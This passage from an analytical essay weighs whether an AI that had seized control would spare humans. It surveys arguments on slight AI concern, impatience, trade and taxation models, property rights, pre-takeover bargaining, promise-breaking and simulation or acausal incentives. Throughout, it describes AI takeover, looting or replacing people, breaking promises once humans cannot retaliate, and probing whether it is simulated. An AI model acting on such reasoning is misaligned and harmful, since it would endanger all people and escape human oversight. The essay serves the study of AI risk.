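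### Why a misaligned AI might care slightly

This argument doesn't apply if the AI has no concern for humans at all. Christiano, who calls such concern "kindness", gives three reasons to doubt that an AI would have none.

His main evidence is human behaviour. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would gladly spend much more than that to protect the environment, to avoid killing people they barely care about, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He puts human kindness at well over a millionth of income. A millionth is about $100 million a year, which is less than a single large conservation charity can spend. People kill cows in enormous numbers for meat and milk, but Christiano claims they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. He argues that an AI that treated humans only as well as people treat cows would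 let them live, because it would gain so little from killing them.

Christiano grants that humans are just one example and that an AI's mind could be very different from a human one, but he thinks one observation is still better evidence than anyone's guess about what minds in general are like. He also denies that people singled out kindness as important because they happen to have it. Any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI would spare it.

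His second reason is that minds formed by messy processes end up with many different preferences, so at least one is likely to involve some concern for others. Suppose an AI's preferences have 100 independent parts of equal weight, and each has a 1% chance of including concern for existing people. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 parts it is over 99%. If one part's share is a hundredth of the AI's resources, that is ten million times the billionth needed to spare humanity.

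The result depends heavily on the 1% figure, which is invented. If the chance for each part were one in a million, 100 parts would give only one chance in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the parts are independent. If the same training produced them all for the same reasons, having more of them would add little. Christiano allows for this, and argues only that the odds improve as an AI's preferences become more varied and unconnected.

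The third reason is that selection would not reliably remove a slight concern for other creatures if it appeared. Training and competition tend to remove traits that make a system perform worse, but a willingness to spend a billionth of its resources on other creatures makes it perform worse by only about a billionth, and chance would swamp so small a disadvantage. Christiano makes an exception for training that often puts kindness and success in conflict, because enough of it would eventually make an AI stop being kind. He also concedes that human brains stopped evolving to be more ruthless at a certain level of intelligence, whereas developers can keep training an AI as it grows more capable.

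Yudkowsky and Soares reject the conclusion and expect an AI to care about something other than living humans. But Christiano's argument only requires slight concern to be moderately likely. If it is, and if it would be enough to save humans, then extinction is far from certain.

### A share of everything or a fixed amount

Slight concern might not be enough. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that caring slightly about something is different from being willing to spend a slight share of one's resources on it. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. A tiny share can also be large in absolute terms. The AI would lose about 17 billion stars by delaying a month, based on Ord's lower count of the stars within reach.

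Whether this is fatal depends on how the AI's satisfaction grows with its resources. Suppose two AIs each control one solar system, and each would give up at most the chance of a second one to keep humanity alive. At this level of resources, they care about humans equally.

One AI's satisfaction rises in proportion to the number of stars it has. Humanity is always worth one star to it. Sparing people would delay it by a month and lose it 17 billion stars, so it kills them. Another AI gets the same satisfaction from every doubling of its resources, so going from one star to two is worth as much to it as going from a billion galaxies to two billion. Humanity is worth one doubling to it. It would lose only about one 40-billionth of a doubling from a month's delay, so it spares people.

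Greenblatt replies that by slight concern he means the second kind. An AI has it if it would give up a billionth of its resources for humans even after learning how much it could otherwise do with them. He concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter in the universe would not spare people, since they would just be an earlier arrangement of that matter. But he thinks the kind of caring he means is fairly natural. Even people with quite utilitarian views, who want to do as much good as possible overall, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The commenter agrees that this describes humans well, but doubts that it fits AIs produced by reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward.

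The most serious weakness in the threshold argument is that Greenblatt defines slight concern as a willingness to give up the resources needed to spare humanity. It follows almost automatically that a patient AI with slight concern would do so. The open question is whether an AI would have that kind of concern, and "slight" is a misleading word for it, because the AI has to value eight billion people above billions of stars. Christiano's picture of a mind with many parts would help the argument if the parts bargain over resources and each gets a share, because a part that cares about humans could then use its share on them however much the AI gains. If the parts instead all feed into a single score that rises in proportion to resources, concern for humans is weighed directly against the value of the stars and may well be outweighed.

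### An AI in a hurry

An AI loses very little from a delay only if it is patient. If it values results 5% less for each year it has to wait, it loses about 0.4% of everything it wants from a month's delay, more than 200 million times what a perfectly patient AI would lose. A concern for humans worth a billionth, or even a thousandth, of everything it wants would not outweigh that loss.

Much milder impatience would also be enough to doom people. Greenblatt counts an AI as too impatient if it loses much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. An AI reaches that limit if it discounts the future by only 0.0012% a year, a rate at which a result loses half its value over 58,000 years. If the AI's concern for humans is worth only a billionth, the limit is a thousand times stricter, and the AI must value something 58 million years away at more than half of what it would be worth today.

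Greenblatt answers that an impatient AI is less likely to take over, because a takeover may take years, by which time much of what it wanted has lost its value, and because it has more reason to accept a deal with humans that benefits it sooner. This answer works for an AI that discounts the future by 5% or 20% a year, but not for one that discounts it by 0.01%. Taking ten years to gain control would reduce the value of that AI's gains by only 0.1%, which would hardly deter it. Yet a month's delay would still reduce their value by about eight parts in a million, thousands of times more than the AI would give up to spare humans if it cared about them only enough to sacrifice a billionth. The argument for survival therefore works only if the AI is patient on the scale of millions of years, and nobody knows whether training would produce such an AI.

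Danger, like impatience, can make delay matter more to an AI. If an AI confined to Earth faced a one-in-a-million chance of destruction each year, waiting a month would reduce what it could expect to gain by one part in 12 million, about 5,000 times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach in that month. It could remove most of that risk by sending a few machines into space before it dealt with the people on Earth. A race between AIs is a harder problem, because a short delay that barely reduces what they gain as a group may let one AI's rivals overtake it.

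### Concern too small to act on

People have many wishes that they would pay a few cents to satisfy but never act on. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example that most people could easily afford the sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed, and almost nobody does it. They use it to make the same point as Arnault's $77, but it also suggests that an AI with a reason to spare humans might not act on it, just as someone who noticed hungry ants might wish them well and still not get the sugar.

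Greenblatt says that humans and their organisations almost never pursue very small priorities well when these have little to do with the rest of their work, because the effort of organising anything outweighs the benefit. An AI might likewise be slightly motivated to keep people alive, be aware of that motivation, and still never act on it. He considers this plausible but unlikely. An AI running a huge industrial expansion would be planning in detail what to do with every part of the Earth, and could add one more task far more easily than a busy government can.

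People would also be hard to overlook. An AI that had just taken power from humans would know a great deal about them, and it would have to decide what to do with the land they lived on. It therefore seems less likely to destroy humans through neglect than humans are to destroy beetles that way.

Still, Christiano's evidence from human spending is weaker here than it looks. Conservation gets its money mostly from people who care about it a great deal, rather than from billions of people who each care at the level of a trillionth and reliably act on it. A population of AIs, or perhaps a single AI with many parts, could also include a few that care strongly, but a unified AI with a uniformly faint preference has no real human counterpart. Greenblatt estimates a chance of around 20% that slight concern wouldn't be enough, whether because of impatience, a race or neglect.

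### Something cheaper than living people

An AI could also satisfy its concern for humans without keeping any of them alive. Soares says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but would rather spend it on helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship. An AI that cared about something like human happiness might likewise prefer to make new minds that were better at being happy. Keeping people alive would also take matter that the AI could use for computing. Another commenter assumed that keeping one person comfortable would take 100 times the person's weight in matter, and estimated that a computer built from that matter and running near the limits of physics could do as much in a second as all of today's computers could do in 3 billion years.

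Greenblatt replied by asking what humans would do if they met aliens who didn't want to be turned into computers. He doubts that people would do anything to the aliens that the aliens considered as bad as death, and he finds it reasonably plausible that an AI would respect the wishes of existing people in the same way. The AI may also gain little by scanning people against their wishes, since rounding them up to scan them could cause nearly as much delay as rounding them up to house them.

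The saving could lead an AI that cared about human minds, but not about what people wanted, to scan everyone and leave the copies switched off. Greenblatt counts copies that never run again as dead, but he thinks an AI that had bothered to make them would probably run some, since that would take almost no resources. An AI might also have a slight preference for using the Earth in some other way, such as covering it with data centres, and satisfying that would take as few resources as satisfying a slight preference for people. It could satisfy both by moving the people first.

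The AI might also get people to agree to be uploaded, which would take fewer resources than keeping them physically alive. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that offered everyone a choice between death, a bare life in a shelter, and an upload with a standard of living a thousand times higher. Most people might well choose the upload. The reader wasn't sure that this counted as consent, since the AI had made the other choices so bad. Greenblatt agreed that such cases are messy, but said that counting every upload made without informed consent as a death would make little difference to his estimates, because he expects an AI that cared at all to keep many people physically alive.

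## The case that an AI would trade with humans or tax them

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive if it expected to gain more from them alive than dead. This argument comes from economics, which has long studied why the strong often trade with the weak, or tax them, when they could rob them instead.

### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky, who thinks it will not save anyone from a superintelligent AI, explains it with two imaginary countries that eat hotdogs in buns:

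| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to make 10 hotdogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to get 30 of each without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Time to get 30 of each with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the time each needs to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns by making hotdogs. With trade, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns, Freedonia makes 15 hotdogs and 60 buns, and Sylvania gives Freedonia 15 hotdogs for 30 buns. Each ends up with 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, and compared with making them all itself, Freedonia saves one hour of work and Sylvania five.

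If Freedonia is an AI and Sylvania is humanity, the AI gains by leaving some work to people, even though it could do all of it faster. But the example assumes that Freedonia has to pay for its hotdogs, and an AI that had taken over could steal them.

### Thompson's four cases

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson asks when stealing would be a mistake even for an AI that cares nothing for people. He imagines an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips, but humans own the zinc. He then removes humanity's protections one at a time.

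In the mildest case, governments can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or cutting off its electricity. The AI would most like to steal without being punished, but it prefers honest trade to punishment, so it trades if punishing it would hurt people less than tolerating the theft. This case describes the world before a takeover, because nobody can punish an AI that has seized effectively all power.

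Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own area. If the local AI takes everything, people permanently move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. A patient AI would rather take only part of the zinc and keep its producers. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". This market protects people only if the rivals don't collude and at least one of them is less greedy.

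In the case closest to a full takeover, one AI dominates and people have nowhere to flee. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country benefits from its prosperity. The AI can loot or tax. Looting brings in S in the first year but only s in each later year, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. Taxing brings in T every year, which is less than S but more than s. The AI's discount factor, δ, is the value it puts on a payment next year as a fraction of the same payment now.

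Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Looting is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

Suppose looting yields 100 at once (S) and 5 in each later period (s), while taxing yields 30 every period (T). Taxing is then the better choice for an AI whose discount factor is above 70/95, or about 0.74. At 0.9, the AI gets 300 from taxing and 145 from looting. At 0.5, it gets 60 from taxing and 105 from looting. An AI has to be very short-sighted to fall below 0.74, and Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that developers who give AIs only short-term goals, hoping to make them safer, could end up with AIs that loot.

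In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have a shaky claim to the same zinc. Thompson adapts this case from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. If people pile up zinc, the AI steals it. So they produce only enough to live on, and the AI can steal very little, ignore them, or pay now for zinc they will make later. It pays in advance when βE is at least I, where E is what the zinc is worth to the AI on delivery, I is what ignoring people is worth, and β is the AI's discount factor over the wait. With E at 40 and I at 30, β has to be at least 0.75. A less patient AI leaves people alone with what little they have. Thompson presents this as the bleakest case, though under his payoffs people paid in advance do better than people who are taxed.

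He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, humans can't flee, and the AI is short-sighted. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, welcomed the paper as a rare formal model of the danger but cautioned against treating any single paper as conclusive.

But people survive even the worst outcome in Thompson's model. The AI can choose how to exploit them but has no option to do without them, so even when it loots, they are still there the next year to produce s.

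### When people use more than they produce

Yudkowsky's main objection is that comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. Sylvania's workers feed themselves from their own land, and Freedonia cannot take that land and put its own workers there, but a victorious AI could do this to humans. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans could gain by trading with Native Americans, but Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

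*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay on Yudkowsky's argument, identifies another assumption, that each party is free to refuse. In the economist David Ricardo's model of comparative advantage, a country that dislikes the terms of trade can support itself. If one country conquers the other, the conqueror still has a reason to assign each worker to the most suitable job, but the conquered may be much worse off than if left alone. The conqueror may take their land as well as their labour.

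An AI can gain far more by taking people's resources than by trading with them. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* supposes that a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But if the AI took the 10,000 joules that the person spent on the video, it could make 500 videos, while the energy it saves by trading is only enough for half a video.

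By the same figures, keeping a person alive would take far more energy than their work would save the AI. A human body uses about 8.6 million joules a day. If all of that energy went into making videos, the person would make 864 of them. The AI could make the same number with about 17,000 joules, a five-hundredth of the energy in the person's food, and growing the food takes far more energy than it contains. The energy figures for hamburgers and videos are invented, but the result would be similar for any AI that was much better than people at turning energy into goods.

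People couldn't get around this by charging more. Yudkowsky compares selling goods to a superintelligent AI with trying to sell Arnault an Oreo for $77. Arnault might get more than $77 of enjoyment from it, but he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds much the same for wages. Once computers can do all economically valuable work, wages approach the value of the computing resources needed to do the same job.

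Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, is optimistic about how AIs will treat people, but he agrees that comparative advantage won't protect human wages. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) treats AIs that can do every job as an enormous increase in the number of workers. The capital they work with can grow too, but land can't. In his model, if labour and capital both grow a thousandfold and land accounts for a tenth of output, wages fall by half unless technology improves enough to make up for it. He thinks technological progress might keep wages up for many years, but he expects physical limits to slow that progress eventually.

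In an economy of humans, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the survivors can then charge more. AIs remove that floor, since they can work for whatever pays for their electricity. Barnett guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, so the two can specialise and trade. That may hold for quite a while. But people also need tools, and *Wages under superintelligence* argues that an AI that got more out of every machine would outbid them for equipment, leaving them only what they could earn with their bare hands. AIs are also much faster to produce. A commenter on *What about the horses* estimated that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, compared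 with 20 minutes for a new AI.

Low wages wouldn't necessarily kill anyone. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that most people will become much richer even as wages collapse, because they also have income from investments. Their survival would then depend on AIs respecting human property rather than wanting human labour.

### Adding replacement to the model

Thompson's result changes if his dominant AI has another option, which is to take everything, get rid of the people and put its own machines on their land. Suppose the AI loots 100 as before, spends 200 on building the machines, and then gets 60 a year from the second year on. Replacement is worth 100 − 200 + 60δ/(1 − δ). The other figures are the same as before, and the best option in each row is in bold:

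| Discount factor | Loot | Tax | Replace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | **105** | 60 | −40 |
| 0.8 | 120 | **150** | 140 |
| 0.9 | 145 | 300 | **440** |
| 0.99 | 595 | 3,000 | **5,840** |

An AI that can replace people with machines taxes them only if its discount factor is between about 0.74 and 0.81. Below that range it is too impatient to tax, and above it, it is patient enough to build the machines. Patience protects people in Thompson's model, but here a sufficiently patient AI will get rid of them whenever machines would bring in more each year than the tax does, however much the machines cost to build. The result therefore depends on whether people can pay more in tax than the AI could get from their land and energy without them. The hamburger example suggests that eventually they couldn't.

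Thompson argues that people could stay useful even if the AI were better at making zinc, because its computing power might be more valuable for designing nanomachines or planning interstellar engineering. The AI would then gain by leaving mundane work to people. This would be convincing if the AI had to do the mining itself, but an AI that could design nanomachines could also design simple mining robots, with only as much intelligence as the job required. Those robots would take almost no computing power away from its more important work. Thompson's argument is strongest in the first months or years after a takeover, when the AI has plenty of ideas but few robots.

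He also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but might harm them, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop if it isn't too hard to agree on terms and enforce them, and that greater harm would give them more incentive to find a way to pay. But bribery works much better between neighbours when courts protect the property of both. If an AI has no use for what people make, they can offer it only the land and materials they own, and after a takeover it can take those for free.

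### Horses and cows

Lowenstein's *The Obsolescence of the Horse* uses the history of horses to show how a long and useful partnership can end. For decades, railways increased demand for horses, though some people in the nineteenth century had expected canals, railways or even bicycles to replace them. Railways moved many more people and goods, which horses then had to carry on short journeys. But by about 1920, machines could do almost anything a horse could. The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States fell from over 25 million in 1920 to around 3 million in 1970.

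The comparison with horses is a good answer to the argument that AI will keep creating work for people because earlier technology did. It also shows that an animal can become too expensive to keep, even for people who like it. Horses needed a great deal of land for feed, and their owners found better uses for the land.

But horses never owned land or made contracts, and people can do both while they still have power. The fall in horse numbers also took longer than a horse's lifetime, so owners could have caused it mostly by breeding fewer foals. An AI that wanted the land sooner would not wait for people to die of old age. Millions of horses are still alive, largely because people enjoy keeping them rather than because of trade.

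The people in Thompson's third case are more like cows, which a farmer feeds and protects because the herd produces something every year. Thompson accepts that an AI might enslave people but argues that self-interest would limit its cruelty. A patient AI would avoid torture if it reduced output, and would provide food, healthcare and education where these paid for themselves.

That protects a workforce, but not everyone in it. Farmers slaughter dairy cows whose milk yield falls, and an AI that kept people for their output would have no selfish reason to feed the very old or the incurably ill. The comparison also depends on cows turning grass, which people can't eat, into milk. Humans eat food that an AI could burn as fuel, grown on land that it could cover with solar panels, and do work that robots could do. If people could make milk more cheaply without cows, farmers would keep far fewer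 of them.

### Whether AIs would respect human property

Some people think AIs would leave human property alone even if human labour were worthless. In AXRP's *48* (2026), a podcast interview, Guive Assadi, who also works at Mechanize, argues that an AI would hesitate to rob humans for fear of being next. He says the other 49 American states could easily amend the constitution and divide up Alaska's property, which he values at about a trillion dollars. They don't, he argues, because everyone else would then wonder whose property was safe and have less reason to work or invest.

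Assadi gives the example of Russia, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all of the country's land and factories after 1917. He says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. But the Bolsheviks were taking property from people whose work the country depended on, whereas an AI that robbed people who produced nothing of value would not lose any output.

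The interviewer, Daniel Filan, made a similar objection: AIs could agree to respect the property of anyone who does useful work and take it from everyone else. Assadi answered that the weakest AIs would expect to become useless themselves as better ones replaced them, and wouldn't want to set that precedent. This is a reasonable answer if there are many independent AIs and each generation makes the last obsolete. It fails if old AIs can upgrade themselves, as Filan suggested, or once progress slows enough that they no longer fear replacement. Assadi asked why people couldn't upgrade themselves too. Filan thought this would be harder for people, because engineers can inspect and change an AI much more easily than a brain.

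Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would see robbing humans as a precedent. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), they point out that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes the farmer is a thief. AIs might also have ways to trust one another that people couldn't share, such as inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a new AI to represent them both. Or there might be only one AI, with no others to fear.

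Barnett expects the boundary between AIs and humans to be much less clear than the one between farmers and hens. He argues that people and AIs will save on computing by running many systems that are only as clever as their jobs require, so some AIs will be no smarter than humans. If the strongest AIs confiscated property, they might take it from everyone who lived off investments, including many AIs. This makes an alliance of all AIs against all humans less likely. But it helps humans only if the weaker AIs have enough power to object, and even then those AIs might accept a rule that excluded only biological humans.

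### Bargaining before a takeover

Barnett argues more broadly that an AI with different goals from ours is more likely to compromise with people than to destroy them. He points out that workers regularly earn more than $77 from billionaires, and that countries with tiny armies or none mostly go uninvaded. The usual explanation in social science is that fighting wastes resources, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer. Rational parties fight mainly because they misjudge each other's strength, can't trust each other's promises or want something they can't divide. Barnett sees little reason to expect these problems between humans and AIs, but *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues that the first two are especially likely.

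*Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AIs, describes an AI that thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over the world. The AI tells its developers so and suggests that they split things 80/20 and leave each other alone. If the developers then show it defences that lower its chances to 5%, the split changes to 95/5. An AI with a 99.9% chance could offer people a thousandth of the reachable universe in return for not resisting.

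How much people can get depends on the AI's chance of winning and on what it would lose by fighting. If the AI would win with probability p, and fighting would use up a share L of everything it could have, it expects p − L from a fight. It will therefore accept any deal that leaves it with more than that, and people can ask for up to 1 − p + L. The values in this table are only illustrations:

| | Chance that the AI wins (p) | Share lost by fighting (L) | Most that people could get |
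| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI that might win | 20% | 5% | 85% |
| AI that almost certainly would | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| AI already in control | 100% | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹³ |

In the last row, killing everyone would delay the AI by a little over four hours, based on Ord's estimate of how much it would lose from a delay. Sheltering people would delay it by a month on Greenblatt's cautious estimate, so it would lose about 170 times as much. An AI that had already won would therefore spare people as part of a bargain only if killing them would delay it more than sheltering them would.

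Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger before a takeover than after one. It is also mostly an argument that a takeover won't happen. An AI that gains power by trading with people, and largely keeps its agreements, hasn't taken over in Greenblatt's sense. If Barnett is right, a takeover is less likely, but people may be no more likely to survive one.

That makes an early settlement important, and several recent proposals aim for one. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein, proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, so each side would have something to lose by turning violent. *Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that people have a lot to bargain with, since they own the computers and the capital and can do physical work that early AIs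 will find hard. Patel compares humanity's future to the position of American retirees today. By his estimate, someone with a six-figure income pays about 20% of it to support old people, mostly because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse.

Retirees can vote, though, and the government that collects the taxes answers to them. One of Patel's critics replied that groups that lose all their economic power rarely keep their political power, citing the European aristocracy. If AIs did nearly all the work, a government would depend on them for revenue and would have less reason to keep protecting people who contributed nothing.

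### Whether an AI would keep its promises

People might try to bargain with an AI before it becomes powerful. For example, they could agree not to shut it down if it promises to look after them later. Such an agreement has the same problem as disarmament between rival countries. *Freeing Thucydides* explains that a country that disarms has to rely on promises its neighbours can break whenever they like.

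Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to break its word. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people keep promises partly because a good reputation helped their ancestors. Evolution couldn't easily produce people who were honest only when it benefited them, so it gave them a general dislike of cheating. They think training is unlikely to give an AI the same instinct. Even people often break their promises when they become much stronger than the other side, as Europeans did when they broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some European powers mostly kept their treaties, and that many rulers have rewarded foreign supporters generously.

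Concern for its reputation wouldn't make the AI keep its promises either. In a long series of dealings, each side behaves well because the other can retaliate next time. In the last round nobody can retaliate, so a selfish player has no reason to cooperate. An AI that had taken over would be in the same position, because humans could no longer retaliate if it broke a promise.

An AI that has taken control might still have a reason to keep a promise to humans if people could have predicted whether it would. MIRI researchers studied this in 2014 using simple programs that could read each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even in a game they play only once, because neither could get the other's cooperation by planning to cheat. If people could examine a young AI in this way, they could refuse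 to release any AI that would later break its promise, so keeping promises would be in an AI's interest.

But people can't read AIs well enough to do this. They would also have to predict the decisions of the superintelligent AI that the young one might become, which is harder than telling whether the young one is sincere. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that most adults don't feel bound by what they promised at age four. The young AI could offer people tools to check its honesty, but people would have no way to know whether the tools worked.

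This is a good reason not to give an AI power in exchange for a promise, but it is weaker evidence that the AI would break every promise. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly discuss a promise to give people a significant fraction of the universe, and keeping people alive would take a tiny share of that. A patient AI that gave even slight weight to keeping its word might therefore spare them, just as one with slight concern for humans might. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that any such preference would take a strange form that didn't involve healthy, free people. If they are right, the AI would keep its promise only if it feared punishment for breaking it. Humans could no longer punish it, but some people think distant civilisations might.

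## The case that other civilisations would reward an AI for sparing humans

An AI that had taken over Earth would have nothing to fear from humans and might care nothing for them. It could still have a selfish reason to spare them if it expected powerful beings elsewhere to reward it for doing so. These beings might be aliens it meets in space or the makers of a simulation it is living in. Some people also think an AI could cooperate with beings it can never contact.

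### Selling people to aliens

An AI spreading through space may eventually meet another civilisation that would pay for humans. The AI could scan people's brains, store the scans and sell them to aliens, who might run the copies and give them somewhere to live. Soares is sceptical of most arguments of this kind but thinks this one is possible. He discusses it in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a 2024 post by David Matolcsi.

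Another civilisation would have to offer the AI a lot to make sparing humans worthwhile. Greenblatt roughly guesses that saving everyone as uploads would lose the AI about a trillionth of the resources it could ever reach, mostly through delay. That is between a billion and a hundred billion stars by Ord's count. Soares gives the example of a buyer who offers one star, which would make up for less than a thousandth of a second's delay. If the AI thought it had only a one in ten chance of ever finding a buyer, it would need to expect at least ten billion stars from one. A civilisation with billions of galaxies could give that much, but would do so only if it wanted humans quite badly.

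The AI might also have to wait tens of millions of years to meet a buyer, and it would have to guess what that buyer might want. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise they would already have reached Earth. Soares expects few of the buyers to be friendly to humans, so he thinks the copies of humans would face a strange future rather than a pleasant one. He still considers "the AI kills us all" a fair summary of this outcome.

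### An AI that might be in a simulation

An AI might also spare people because it suspects that it is in a computer simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation is watching how it treats humans. Matolcsi traces this idea to Rolf Nelson, who posted it on the SL4 message board in 2007. Bostrom mentioned it briefly in *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". The AI is captured in the sense that it acts on what possible simulators might want, whether or not they exist.

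Soares attacked several versions of the idea in a 2022 essay about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Matolcsi thought the essay had left out the best version, which works like this:

1. In some worlds, humans or creatures like them solve alignment and settle a large part of the universe with the help of a friendly superintelligent AI.
2. They use a small share of their resources to simulate many civilisations on the verge of building advanced AI. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, they let life evolve on real planets and watch it with tiny robots.
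3. In some of these simulations, a misaligned AI takes over. To earn a reward, it has to prevent anyone from building a rival AI but otherwise leave humans alone. It must also change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
4. It has to make that change before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real.
5. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on.

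An AI that really has taken over Earth can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to behave as the simulators want. Once it has changed its code, it can take the rest of the universe.

Let p be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in such a simulation. By sparing people, it gains ten planets if it is simulated and gives up one, the Earth, if it isn't. If it values planets in proportion to their number, it should spare people when 10p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11 (about 9%).

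That condition isn't demanding if humans sometimes keep control. Suppose they do so in one world out of ten, and each successful civilisation runs one simulation of a takeover. For every nine real takeovers there is then one simulated one, so p is 10%, which is barely enough. If successful civilisations run 100 simulations each, p rises to 92%.

But the AI would give up more than a planet. On the earlier figures, a month's delay would lose it 17 billion stars, and ten planets wouldn't make up for that. Matolcsi says he made up the number ten and that the reward should be well above whatever the AI expects to lose. He estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most one part in 100 million of what it could reach, even if aliens were expanding towards it. He thinks future people would readily give it one part in ten million. That reward is again ten times the loss, so the threshold is still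 1 in 11.

### Whether the simulators would reward mercy

Soares saw no particular reason to think that simulators would reward an AI for being nice to people, since they might reward it for something else. Matolcsi replied that the AI would ask who could want to simulate Earth at this exact moment, and that humanity's descendants are an obvious answer. Misaligned AIs might run such simulations too, but he thought human descendants would have at least as good a reason to. He wrote the post partly so that a future AI could read it and learn that some humans want to carry out the plan.

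One commenter pointed out that an AI that had wiped out humanity could run its own simulations, so that its younger self would think it was probably in one of those and could safely ignore people. If the AI won in most worlds, it could run many more simulations than the surviving humans could. Matolcsi answered that most of the resources would go to the rewards, not the simulations. Some people would give up many planets to save Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally would not give up more than one to gain one. This is a good reason to think humans would offer more for Earth than the AI would, but it doesn't show that the AI would think humans were the most likely simulators.

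Soares also objects that some versions of the plan amount to threats. If people create copies of an AI only to make them worse off when they refuse a demand, an AI that gives in encourages people to make more threats, so a sensible AI would ignore such demands. Matolcsi agrees that nobody should threaten AIs, and designed his offer so that even an AI that refuses is glad to have existed. The offer is also limited because the simulators might refuse to provide something cruel on any planet, and an AI that wanted it could work that out in advance. Matolcsi hopes for compromises in such cases. For example, an AI that loved fox-hunting might get thirty planets instead of ten but have to hunt robot foxes that feel nothing.

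Matolcsi originally hoped to get much more from an AI that wanted only to survive. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with humans, give it a 50% chance of surviving if it merely left people alone, and give it at most a 25% chance if it harmed them. If the successor would also protect it in the real world, handing over power would be its best choice, however small the chance that it was in a simulation. But other civilisations could simulate the same AI and make their own demands. After Greenblatt and others raised this in the comments, Matolcsi agreed that the scheme probably wouldn't work.

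### Trading with worlds where humans kept control

The simulations may not be necessary. In acausal trade, two parties who can't communicate cooperate because each predicts what the other would do. Here, one party is a civilisation that kept control of its AI, and the other is an AI that took control in a different world. That world might be a distant region of a very large universe. It might also be another branch of reality, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right and every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch.

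Suppose humans keep control in one world and an AI wins in another that counts equally:

| | World that humans control | World that the AI controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without trade | Humans have everything | The AI has everything |
| With trade | Humans give the AI's goals ten planets | The AI leaves humans the Earth |

Overall, the AI gains nine planets and humans lose nine. But many people would gladly give up ten planets out of billions so that humanity also survived in the other world.

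The humans reward the AI only if they predict that it would spare people, so the AI can benefit from sparing people only if the prediction is good. If the humans predict correctly with probability a, an AI that spares people can expect 10a planets, and one that doesn't can still expect 10(1 − a) because the humans sometimes predict wrongly. The difference is more than one planet if a is above 55%. The prediction can therefore be rough, but it must depend on the AI's actual choice rather than be a random guess.

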